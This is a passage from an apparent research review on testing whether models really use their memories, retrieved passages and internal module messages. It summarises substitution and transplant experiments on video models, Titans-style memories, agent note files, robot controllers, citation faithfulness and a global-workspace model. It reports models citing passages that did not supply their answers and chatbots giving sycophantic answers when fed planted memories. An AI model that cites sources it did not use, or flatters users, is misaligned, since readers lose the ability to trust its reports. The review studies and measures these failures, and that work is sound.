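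To rule out a weaker signal as the explanation, they fixed the size of the memory's change to the model's state and rotated only its direction. Recovery fell from 101% to 29% after the first quarter of the rotation and to 2% after the second.

These experiments show that the memory has to supply a particular kind of vector, not just a strong signal. They are weaker evidence of repair, because a network trained on one kind of input will often fail on a very different kind, whatever it uses the input for. Training the same small attachment with nothing to retrieve would be a more direct test. If the attachment still reduced the error as much, the designers could keep it and drop the stored past data.

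For these models, better retrieval could improve only the part of the gain that depends on the right content, and that part is close to zero on Ego-Exo4D. This also held when Tiwari and colleagues replaced ten reads in a row instead of one. The average memory still recovered about the full benefit, while the share recovered by memories from a wrong scene fell from 102% to 89%.

### Memories trained together with the model

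A memory attached to a frozen model might be a special case, since the rest of the model never learned to use it. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also tested two systems that had learned to use a memory in training. WorldMem generates video of the game Minecraft and retrieves earlier frames to keep the world consistent. They scored its frames by PSNR, a measure of how closely the pixels match the true video, over 1,000 cases:

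| What WorldMem reads | PSNR (higher is better) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 21.4 | 100% |
| Memory of another place on the same trajectory | 20.9 | 94.1% |
| Average memory from the same scene | 17.8 | 62.3% |
| Memory from an unrelated trajectory in a different landscape | 16.0 | 43.7% |
| Zeros | 11.9 | 0% |

WorldMem needs a memory from the right surroundings, but a memory of the exact place helps little more. The 43.7% recovered by the unrelated memory is hard to interpret, because WorldMem has no setting without memory and the researchers had to use zeros as the baseline. Zeros can themselves harm a model, as they did in Kshirsagar's chess model. If WorldMem would score 16.0 with no memory, the unrelated memory would recover nothing. The memory from the same trajectory would still recover about 91%, so that result doesn't depend much on the baseline.

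SAM 2 follows an object through a video by marking its outline in each frame. Its spatial memory stores features of earlier frames together with the object's outline, and a separate "object pointer" summarises the object in a vector. The scores below combine the accuracy of the marked region and its boundary, and 1 is a perfect match. The first column covers frames from ten videos in which the object is usually visible. The second covers 100 cases where the object has just reappeared after at least five frames out of sight.

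| What SAM 2 reads | Object usually visible | Object just reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 0.926 | 0.459 |
| Spatial memory of another object | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Identity-free spatial memory | 0.126 | 0.003 |
| Zeros as spatial memory | 0.173 | 0.036 |
| Pointer to another object | 0.927 | 0.385 |

When the tracked object is visible, another object's spatial memory recovers only about 1% of the benefit that the correct memory gives over zeros. This is strong evidence that SAM 2 depends on the content of its spatial memory. But the substitutes came from other videos, so the substituted object usually wasn't in the frame for SAM 2 to follow. Swapping the memories of two objects in the same frame would be a stricter test, because a model that uses the content should then outline the other object.

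The pointer looks vestigial in tests on visible objects alone, but it affects the score when an object returns. In the 49 cases where SAM 2 found the object again with its correct memory, a wrong pointer reduced the score from 0.910 to 0.757.

### Titans and memories that learn while reading

Google researchers introduced Titans in late 2024. Its memory is a small network M whose weights change as the model reads. The model turns each piece of input into a key k and a value v, and the memory learns on the spot to produce v when given k. With ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖² as its loss, each update is

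Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

where θ sets the size of the step, η determines how much of the previous update carries over, and α makes the memory gradually forget. Surprising input has a large gradient and changes the memory more. To recall something, the model gives the memory a query and reads its output. Titans also has persistent tokens, learned vectors that it adds to every input and that stay fixed while it reads.

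Google had released no code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version themselves. It splits each input into chunks and relies on the memory to connect them. When guessing hidden words in news articles, the full model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.0431. It scored 0.0399 without the memory and 0.0429 without the persistent tokens. Only 5% to 6% of the guesses were right in any version, so these differences are small in absolute terms.

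The memory made a larger difference in recommending films, where it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.342 to 0.437. This measure is higher when the right film appears nearer the top of the list. The version without memory also lacked persistent tokens, but these had contributed almost nothing on the news articles. BERT4Rec, an established model that doesn't split the viewing history into chunks, scored 0.445, so the memory seems to make up for most of what the model loses by splitting its input.

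Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and kept updating it at test time. After 50 passes, accuracy and F1 had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made them worse. This may be because the frozen layers keep producing the same keys and values and can't adapt as the memory changes. The experiment tests whether the model can learn something lasting through its memory, but not whether the memory can carry a fact from one chunk to the next, which is closer to its designed function.

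In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) question whether memories of this kind work by memorising. They retrained two related models with the sign of the memory's update reversed, so that each step made the memory worse at producing the right value. Both models did slightly better. The language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and the image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

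A simple case shows why this can happen. Let the memory be a single matrix W, with a loss that rewards agreement between kW and v. Each step adds ηkᵀv to the matrix, so a later query q reads

q(W₀ + ηΣ kᵢᵀvᵢ)

Reversing the update changes the plus sign in the formula to a minus. But trained weights produce the values, so the model can learn to produce −v instead of v, which cancels the change. The formula is the same as for linear attention, an older mechanism that sums past values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Liu and colleagues prove that deeper memory networks can take a similar form if their last layer is linear. They didn't test Titans, but it meets the conditions of their proof.

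They conclude that these layers don't store and retrieve information. That seems too strong, since the sum still contains information from earlier inputs and the query still affects what the model reads. But their results do show that a memory can be useful without fitting its keys to its values well, even though successive update rules were designed to improve that fit.

A good score with such a memory can also depend on another part of the model. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) limited the first four layers of a small Llama model to short windows of text and added a Titans-style memory for everything earlier. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, accuracy was 23.9% with short windows alone, 40.5% with the memory and 43.3% with the original model. The memory also raised the success rate for finding a single fact hidden in a 16,000-token text from 0% to 88%.

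But the later layers could still attend to the whole text. When Pan and Behrouz limited those layers to short windows too, only the memory could carry information from one segment of text to later ones. The memory still raised accuracy on QuALITY from 26.8% to 35.2%, but the model could no longer retrieve hidden facts reliably. In the main version, the memory may therefore mostly repair the output of the first four layers so that attention in the later layers can find the fact. Giving the model a memory of a different document would help test this.

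### Agents that keep notes in files

An agent's memory can be as simple as a folder of text files. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on shopping, programming, research and machine-learning tasks. Some tasks were too long for the model's input, so the system periodically cleared the history and the agent had to continue from the files it had saved.

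To test whether the content of these files mattered, they took tasks in which the agent had saved something before the first clearing. They continued each task from the state immediately after that clearing in three ways: with the files intact, with the files emptied, and with the files filled with text of similar length from a different task of the same kind. Averaged over the four kinds of task, emptying the files reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and filling them with text from another task reduced it by 11.5.

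Compared with empty files, the wrong notes provide about 18% of the benefit that the right notes do, so most of the benefit depends on having the right notes. Emptying the files reduced success most in shopping, by 29.4 points. Each shopping task has six sessions, and the customer's requirements and earlier purchases affect the later sessions. In programming, the agent also keeps the code it has already changed, which gives it another source of information about its earlier work.

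Luo and colleagues also restricted the trained agent to a single file for its notes. Its success rate in shopping fell from 97.1% to 0% because it kept trying to write to other files. An agent trained from the start with one file learned to put its notes there, but its average success rate across all tasks was 41.8%, compared with 54.4% for the full agent. The drop in shopping shows how much the full agent had come to rely on several files, but it overstates how much the task requires them.

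The content of a memory can also do harm. *PersistBench* (2026) tests chatbots with stored information about their users, written so that it tends to provoke mistakes. Between 59% and 100% of the answers were sycophantic, depending on the model. Swapping in memories from other test cases greatly reduced the failure rates, so the models do use the content of their memories, but in places where they shouldn't.

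### Robots whose memory changes the movement but not the choice

A change in a robot's action is weak evidence that the robot is using its memory. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot controller called Mem-0 on a task in which it picks up a block and later returns it to the tray it came from. They built pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but the final scene was the same, with both trays empty, so the controller could identify the right tray only from memory.

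Swapping the memories changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. The action favoured the correct tray 73% of the time, but it was correct with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. The errors were concentrated at one of the four tray positions, where the robot was correct only 11.5% of the time. On a second task, exchanging two blocks, swapping the memories changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot moved towards.

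The timing of the measurement matters, though. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's whole history in the middle of the tray task. With its own history put back, the robot succeeded in 47 of 48 runs. With the history of a run that had a different original tray, it went to that run's tray all 48 times. When the swap came early in the task, the robot's first movements afterwards didn't favour either tray, even though it later went to the one in its memory. Measuring only those movements would have suggested that the memory had no effect on the choice.

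Although the memory doesn't determine the choice that the researchers tested, the block-exchange task depends on it at some other point. Wiping the memory partway through reduced success from 26 to 6 of 36 episodes, and restoring one 4,096-byte record raised it to 20.

### Separating facts from disturbance

Any change to a robot's memory may disturb its movements slightly, and a small disturbance can turn success into failure. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, propose a protocol that takes this into account. It covers vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, and asks four questions:

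- Does the memory improve success overall?
- Does the task require memory, and does the changed content reach the part that reads it?
- Do changes to the memory alter individual outcomes?
- Do changes to the relevant fact alter more outcomes than changes that preserve it?

The first and third questions need different measures. If a change to the memory turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes in n paired runs, the success rate falls by (b − c)/n, but the share of changed outcomes is (b + c)/n. In a task that required remembering one of three colours, putting a different fact in memory changed 16.1% of outcomes but lowered the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points.

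For the fourth question, the protocol compares several changes. Across 388 pairs of runs with three or five colours, exact repeats changed no outcomes. Changing stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent changed 11.9% of outcomes, although the procedure for inserting the numbers may have contributed. Replacing a memory with one containing the same fact changed 13.1%, and using one containing a different fact changed 14.2%. Averaged over the two versions of the task, the fact itself accounted for about 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

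This doesn't prove that the robot can't use such facts. It saw the colour again in the second attempt, so it didn't need to remember it from the first, and its success rate was close to chance. The replacement also affected only some of the robot's memory reads.

Luo, Xie and colleagues therefore built ChainBench, in which a robot sees an object in a drawer, goes through unrelated episodes and then has to choose between two closed drawers. Without memory, the robot chose correctly in 53.0% of 202 trials and completed the task in 39.1%. With memory, it always chose correctly and completed the task in 74.3%, the same rate as when the researchers told it which drawer was correct. The remaining failures came from the robot's movements.

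In a separate test of 401 trials, replacing a record with another that contained the same fact changed no decisions, while changing the fact changed all 401. But a script, not a learned memory, read the records by matching them to stored examples. The result shows that the protocol can detect the use of a specific fact, though it detected no such use in any of the learned memories.

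## Retrieved passages and their citations

Retrieved passages are easier to test than the memory of a video model or a robot, because an experimenter only has to edit text. Many systems also make the model cite the passage each sentence is based on.

### Two lessons from before 2025

In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced RETRO, a language model that handles text in chunks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). After each chunk, it searches a database for chunks with a similar embedding, a vector meant to capture their meaning. It then uses those chunks, and the text that followed them, to predict what comes next. With a database of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer weights. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed its performance both to copying retrieved text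 and to using retrieved knowledge more generally.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a small RETRO for *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, but it did slightly more harm than good on tokens that didn't appear in the retrieved text. The gain came "almost exclusively" from tokens the model could copy. In a follow-up paper, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the gain correlated more strongly with word overlap (0.494) than with embedding similarity (0.328). Searching by matching words instead, without retraining the model, lowered perplexity from 10.87 to 8.95, compared with 14.00 for no retrieval. Copying does use a passage's content, so this retriever did contribute, but there was little sign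 of the broader use that Borgeaud and colleagues had described.

Nearest-neighbour language models gave a different lesson. They store a vector for every context in a body of text, together with the word that came next. To predict word w after context c, they find the stored contexts closest to c and mix the words that followed them with the ordinary prediction:

p(w | c) = (1 − λ) p_LM(w | c) + λ p_kNN(w | c)

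Retrieval helps even when the store contains only text the model has already trained on. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) replaced the store with a second output matrix, which has one trained vector per word and reads the model's state at a slightly earlier point. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35 without retrieval, compared with 19.10 for the full system. By their count, the second matrix recovered 55% of the gain. The rest still depended on the store, since perplexity kept falling as the store grew, and giving each word more trained vectors didn't close the gap.

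### Changing a value and asking again

In today's usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, the system puts the passages in the prompt and the model writes an answer with citations. A reader will take a citation to mean that the passage supports the sentence and also that the sentence came from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the second part with a content substitution:

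1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers pick a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
4. The model answers the question again.

If the new answer gives the false value, they label the claim contextual. If it repeats the original value, which is no longer in the prompt, they label it parametric. They discard the 19% to 24% of cases in which neither value appears.

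When the retrieved passages contained the year 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. This absurd answer shows that the model used the passages. When the same model was asked about the Seljuk Empire and the passages contained the year 1866, it answered 1037, the true date of the empire's founding, and cited two of the passages as the source.

| Model | Claims with a label | From parametric memory | 95% confidence interval |
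|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5 to 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1 to 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0 to 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4 to 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6 to 19.4 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models rely more on parametric memory, though the evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B relies on parametric memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

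These figures come from ASQA, a set of factual questions where about 70% of answers contain a suitable number. On two other question sets, fewer than a quarter of answers did. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original value in only 4 of 89 labelled claims on one and 3 of 124 on the other. Nobody knows whether the same is true of claims without numbers.

### How far the false value is from the truth

The rates above are for dates moved by 18 to 40 years. On two models, Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes:

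| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right not to move an event by 150 years. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the quantity as resistance to contradicting evidence, and think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where claims come from. The Seljuk example is extreme because their program shifts dates before 1600 by a different rule and moved this one by 829 years.

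The table also suggests that many claims have no single source. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate more than triples between the smallest change and the largest, so for some claims the model must follow the passages when the false date is close to the original and its weights when the date is far off. With the original passages, both sources give the same value and either could be enough, so the test only shows which one the model follows when they differ.

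The prompt also affects the rate, which rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no detectable difference.

### The titles

The first version of this test replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage could have the title "2016 Summer Olympics" above text that dated the games to 2029. If the model answered 2016, it might have read the date in the title, but the test counted the answer as parametric.

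Abbas and colleagues found the mistake by having people label some of the cases without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels disagreed on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of these disagreements had the same cause. In 31% to 95% of the cases labelled parametric, depending on the model and question set, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this lowered the parametric rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The uncorrected rates were fairly similar across models and question sets, and the researchers at first took this similarity for a stable finding. Any substitution test can fail this way if a copy of the original content remains somewhere the model can read it.

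### Citations that played no part in the answer

The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights cited a passage for 89% to 100% of parametric claims, which came from their weights, about as often as they did for contextual claims. The cited passage can't have supplied the original value in a parametric claim, because the edit had removed that value from every passage.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for answering first and then looking for a passage to cite. It tests for this by inserting part of the model's answer into a passage that doesn't support it and checking whether the model cites that passage. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a better control. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger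 and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The model switched its citation to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, where the model had not cited that passage. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None of the three did better, and one did slightly worse. The comparison would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more.

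Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their result can be read another way, because the cartoon summary does state part of the claim once the words are in it, and the model was prompted to answer from the passages. Either way, their rate needn't match the one from Abbas and colleagues, who tested the answer rather than the citation, since a model can take a fact from one passage and cite another.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study what makes Llama-3.1-8B cite a document. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and measured how strongly it preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect on this preference, even though the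 question was identical in both runs. That state seems to encode that the document also mentions Uganda. The state at the answer itself was not among the most important. The model may therefore cite a document because the names match, and produce the answer by a separate mechanism. But the documents that matched the question also contained the answer, so a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital would be a stricter test.

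### Checking support and deleting passages

Regenerating every answer with false passages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker way to find parametric claims. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen parametric claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen contextual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

The standard way to check whether a passage supports a claim is to use an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Across the six language models, this check scored between 0.452 and 0.553, no better than chance. Three other entailment models were no more useful. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model that post-rationalises answers from its weights and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support the claim.

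That argument holds for ordinary passages, where even a perfect check of support couldn't reveal a claim's source, but it doesn't explain the scores in this experiment, because the checker was given the edited passages, which contradict the parametric claims. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 parametric claims had its value in the passage it cited, compared with 96.5% of the cited contextual claims. An accurate checker would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model gave the parametric claims a higher average support score, 0.329 compared with 0.214, so it seems not to have detected the changed numbers.

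Deletion methods remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model's claim becomes. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667. ContextCite, a published method that combines many random deletions, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Other passages often contain the same value, and the weights may too, so the claim stays likely after a deletion whichever source the model relied on, just as using blank passages couldn't distinguish the two invented networks that both scored 90.

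### What the model knew and what it used

The best detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value. One of them uses entropy, which is low when the model is sure of the next token:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

The detector computes H(p₀) − H(p₁), the amount of uncertainty the passages remove, where p₀ is the model's prediction without the passages and p₁ is its prediction with them. A small difference suggests that the model could already predict the value without the passages. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with about 0.7 or less for similar comparisons over a whole sentence.

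Nearly all of this signal comes from p₀. For five of the six models, the entropy without passages did about as well on its own, and the entropy with passages did no better than chance. The detector therefore mostly tests whether the model already knows a fact, which is a poor guide to whether it uses that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without passages for 220 claims. When the passages contained a false value, it followed them on 191 of these and kept to its own answer on 29. Among the 205 claims it couldn't answer alone, 6 were parametric. Knowing a fact made a parametric answer about four times as likely, but still uncommon. Among the claims the model already knew, the detector's AUROC dropped to 0.651.

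A system that warned readers about suspicious citations would therefore raise many false alarms. If missing a parametric claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, warnings are worth giving only when more than 1/(1 + c) of them are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the warnings must be correct, and the highest share on any model was 45%. Warnings could be worth giving if a missed claim were several times as bad as a false alarm. In practice, the detector would also have to find the disputed number itself, which lowered its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668.

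Looking inside the model hasn't solved this problem so far. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) find internal signs that a document was in a model's pretraining data, but they say their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used".

One could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 7 to 32 billion weights, which had to reply either "context" or "knowledge". A language model keeps a cache of internal vectors for the text it has processed, which it uses when processing later text. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the model had answered never changed the reply. The researchers then copied in the cached vectors for the question and answer from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document.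 The reply always matched the run the vectors came from.

The reply therefore depends on traces left over from answering, not simply on rereading the document. But the two runs differed in whether the document contained the answer, so the traces might record only that the answer was available there. Afendulev and colleagues say they can't separate this from the model having used the document. There is some evidence of use, since adjusting the cached vectors in the same direction while the model was answering changed which source it answered from, though less reliably. The experiments also include only runs in which the model's reply was the expected one to begin with, so they don't measure how often such replies are right.

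### A model that noticed the false value

Qwen2.5-14B often gave a third kind of answer, beyond the two that Abbas and colleagues had expected. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, with passages that contained the date 2029, it gave that date, cited two passages and added that "this could be an error in the provided information". In 140 cases, a quarter of its records, the answer contained both the false value and the true one and objected to the source. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. About four-fifths of the 140 cases involved an ordinary year, so impossible future dates explain few of them. The number rose from 43 with the smallest change in date to 193 with the largest.

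These answers are hard to label. Abbas and colleagues count them as contextual because they give the false value, which produces the rate of 13.3% for this model. Leaving them out gives 20.0%. Counting them all as parametric would give 47%, and the people who labelled a sample chose "parametric" for at least 15 such answers. None of these choices is clearly right, because the model used both sources and reported the conflict, which is probably what a reader would want. This also weakens the comparison between model sizes, which depends on how these answers are counted because only the largest model gives them often.

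The test is also less informative about normal use if the model detects that a passage has been changed, because it may process a passage that appears to contain an error differently from other passages. Small, plausible changes reduce this problem but don't remove it.

More recent models don't flag every conflict either. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models were given documents written to support wrong answers to exam questions they could reliably answer. On multiple-choice questions, about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In more realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25% as the false claim became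 more plausible. A plausible false value should therefore still draw no objection much of the time, but researchers need to count the objections for each model they test.

### Correct passages that don't help

A model may ignore its passages because it already knows the answer, but small models can also fail to use a passage they need. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models a passage containing the right answer to questions they had failed to answer alone. Qwen2.5-7B then got 14.6% of them right, the 3B model 12.8%, the 1.5B model 10.0%, and a model with 360 million weights none. Adding such a passage also made the 7B model get 42% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong, and the 1.5B model 57%. Telling the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

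Some of this is due to strict marking, which accepted only the exact answer. Accepting longer answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey's Qwen models were also compressed, and some passages mentioned the answer only in passing, without answering the question.

Qwen2.5-7B can rarely use a passage here, but it followed the passages for 92% of claims in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. These results are compatible because that experiment tested only claims whose value already appeared in both the answer and the passages, which leaves out most cases where the model had failed to find the answer. Its rates therefore don't measure how often retrieval works.

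A model can also depend on its passages more than is useful. For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) told a compressed Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With irrelevant passages, it answered in none of the 147 runs. It got 83.7% right when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge, compared with 77.6% when it had to rely on the retrieved passages. The study used only 37 different questions, about well-known subjects, so the 6-point gap may not hold elsewhere.

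Most of the loss came from questions for which the retriever had missed the relevant text. When asked which team Colin Kaeprenick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. This is a failure if the retriever is meant to add to what the model knows, but it is what the designers asked for if the retriever is meant to ensure that every answer has a source.

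## A shared channel between modules: relaying or computing

A retrieved passage is text, so an experimenter can change one value in it and check whether the answer changes. But modules inside a network usually exchange vectors that nobody can read directly. Cutting the connection shows whether the receiving module needs the vector, but not whether that module computes the answer from the vector or relays an answer the vector already contains.

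To tell these cases apart, He and Wu built a small language model based on Global Workspace Theory. Dehaene and Naccache credit the original idea to Bernard Baars in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work largely independently. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of these processors, so that any of them can read it and act on it.

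The model, AFGW, has 6.9 million weights and four modules. Its input is a list of facts such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". One module can read only the facts about who holds what, another only the facts about where people are, and the other two can't read any facts. The model goes through four rounds to produce each word of its answer. In each round, every module e writes a message pₑ, and the workspace combines the messages into one broadcast:

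b = Σ πₑpₑ

The learned weights πₑ determine how much of each message gets through. Every module receives the same b in the next round and can use it to choose which fact to look up. The output layer can't read the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through the module that produces it. The training loss covered only the final answers, so the messages were learned without direct supervision.

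### Room, kitchen or hospital

Answering the question "Where is the football?" requires two facts: who holds the football and where that person is. The sender is the module that has the facts about who holds each object. The receiver has the facts about where people are, and it gives the answer.

The original facts put Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor is a second input, whose facts put Bill in the kitchen with the football. He and Wu run the model on the original input but replace the sender's message with the one it wrote for the donor. There are three answers to look for:

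- "Room" means that the receiver ignored the new message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message held the donor's finished answer and the receiver relayed it.
- "Hospital" means that the message identified Bill and the receiver looked up his location in its own memory.

"Hospital" is the wrong answer to both inputs, so the receiver can't have copied it from the donor. It comes from combining the donor's fact about the football with the original fact about Bill.

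An ordinary swap uses a donor that differs only in the sender's facts. In that donor, Bill would have the football but still be in the hospital. Relaying the donor's answer and looking up Bill's location would then both give "hospital". Telling them apart requires a donor that also differs in the receiver's facts.

### The four tests and their calibration

The transplant is the second of four tests:

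1. Dependence: replace every broadcast with zeros and see which questions the model can still answer.
2. Content: transplant a message from a donor chosen to give three different answers.
3. Mechanism: change only the receiver's queries, the vectors it uses to look up facts. One version keeps the transplanted message but restores the original queries. The other keeps the original message but installs the queries that the transplant produced.
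4. Breadth: send one transplanted message to three receivers that know different things, and check whether each combines it with its own facts.

He and Wu checked that the second test gives correct results by building small networks whose computation they knew in advance. In the relay design, the part that writes the answer receives only the sender's message, so the sender must compute the location. In the other design, the sender identifies a person and the receiver looks up the location. They trained two networks of each design, and all four answered every test question correctly. Switching off the channel left between 3% and 26% of answers correct. After a transplant, each relay network gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases, and each of the other two networks gave the combined answer in all 1,024.

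This calibration shows that the test can identify both computations in clear cases. A trained network that sometimes relays and sometimes combines would be harder to classify, and the test would have to measure how often the network does each.

### What the trained models do with a message

The four main AFGW models correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone.

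With the workspace off, the models got 21% to 27% of the two-fact questions right, while the best possible guesses from the receiver's facts alone would have got 46% to 53%. Like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, these models had come to depend on a component more than the task required.

The transplant produced the combined answer, the equivalent of "hospital", in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the donor's answer in 1.0%, and the original answer in 0.7%. Without a transplant, the combined answer appeared in 0.4% of cases. These receivers were therefore doing their share of the computation.

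The third test shows that the message works by redirecting the receiver's search from Jeff's record to Bill's. Restoring the receiver's original queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases, even with the donor's message still in place. Installing the new queries without the donor's message reproduced the transplant's output, also in 2,047 cases. Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration left at least 93% of the transplant's effect intact. Queries from another donor, in which a third person had the football, produced the answer for that person in 572 of 586 cases.

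AFGW's output layer reads the looked-up fact directly, which might have encouraged this mechanism. Four models without that connection still worked by redirecting lookups, but spread them over more rounds.

For the breadth test, He and Wu trained two models with receivers for people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message made all three receivers give their own combined answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without it. The models never reproduced the donor's full set of answers.

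### Two models that ablation can't distinguish

The main models had little chance to relay, because the sender couldn't read where anyone was. In eight further models, either the sender or the receiver could read both kinds of fact. One module could have done all the work in these models, but they still gave the combined answer in 97% of cases.

The training data can change this. He and Wu trained two more models in which the sender could read everything. For one, they randomly changed the receiver's location facts in every two-fact training example without changing the right answer, so only the sender had reliable information about the answer. The other model, the control, trained on intact facts. Both were tested on intact facts. The table gives the number of cases out of the same 512.

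| Test | Trained with unreliable receiver facts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, workspace on | 512 | 510 |
| Correct, workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Ordinary swap: donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-answer transplant: donor's answer | 512 | 0 |
| Three-answer transplant: combined answer | 0 | 512 |

Both models depend on the workspace, and an ordinary swap changes every answer in both. Only the three-answer transplant shows that the workspace relays finished answers in one model and combines facts in the other.

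He and Wu confirmed this by changing location facts in one module at a time during testing. They made 1,171 changes that should have affected the answer. The relaying model followed the sender's copy in 1,168 cases and never the receiver's. The control followed the receiver's copy every time. Correcting an outdated location in the receiver's memory would therefore fix the control's answer but not the relaying model's.

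Less extreme training data also produced relaying. When the receiver's facts were unreliable in only a quarter of the two-fact training examples, four models gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. He and Wu cite earlier examples of learned channels carrying something their designers didn't intend, such as when agents developed codes for answers instead of messages built from meaningful parts.

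A channel between modules can also be vestigial. In another workspace model, one module could read all the facts, and the output layer could read the workspace directly. Two trained versions answered every test question correctly, and half of the questions required two facts. On a sample of 2,048 questions, zeroing the broadcast to the modules changed no answers, and neither did replacing it with a donor's. The module with the facts did all the lookups itself. But zeroing the workspace where the output layer read it made 405 answers wrong, so the workspace was still useful for holding output.

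### A useful channel that ablation almost misses

Most large networks have more than one route between any two parts. To study this, He and Wu added a direct link between the two fact-reading modules and trained two models, zeroing the workspace in half of the examples. These models got 364 and 363 answers right out of 512, fewer than the main models.

| Change to the workspace | Model 1 | Model 2 |
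|---|---|---|
| Replaced with zeros: correct answers lost | 22 | 6 |
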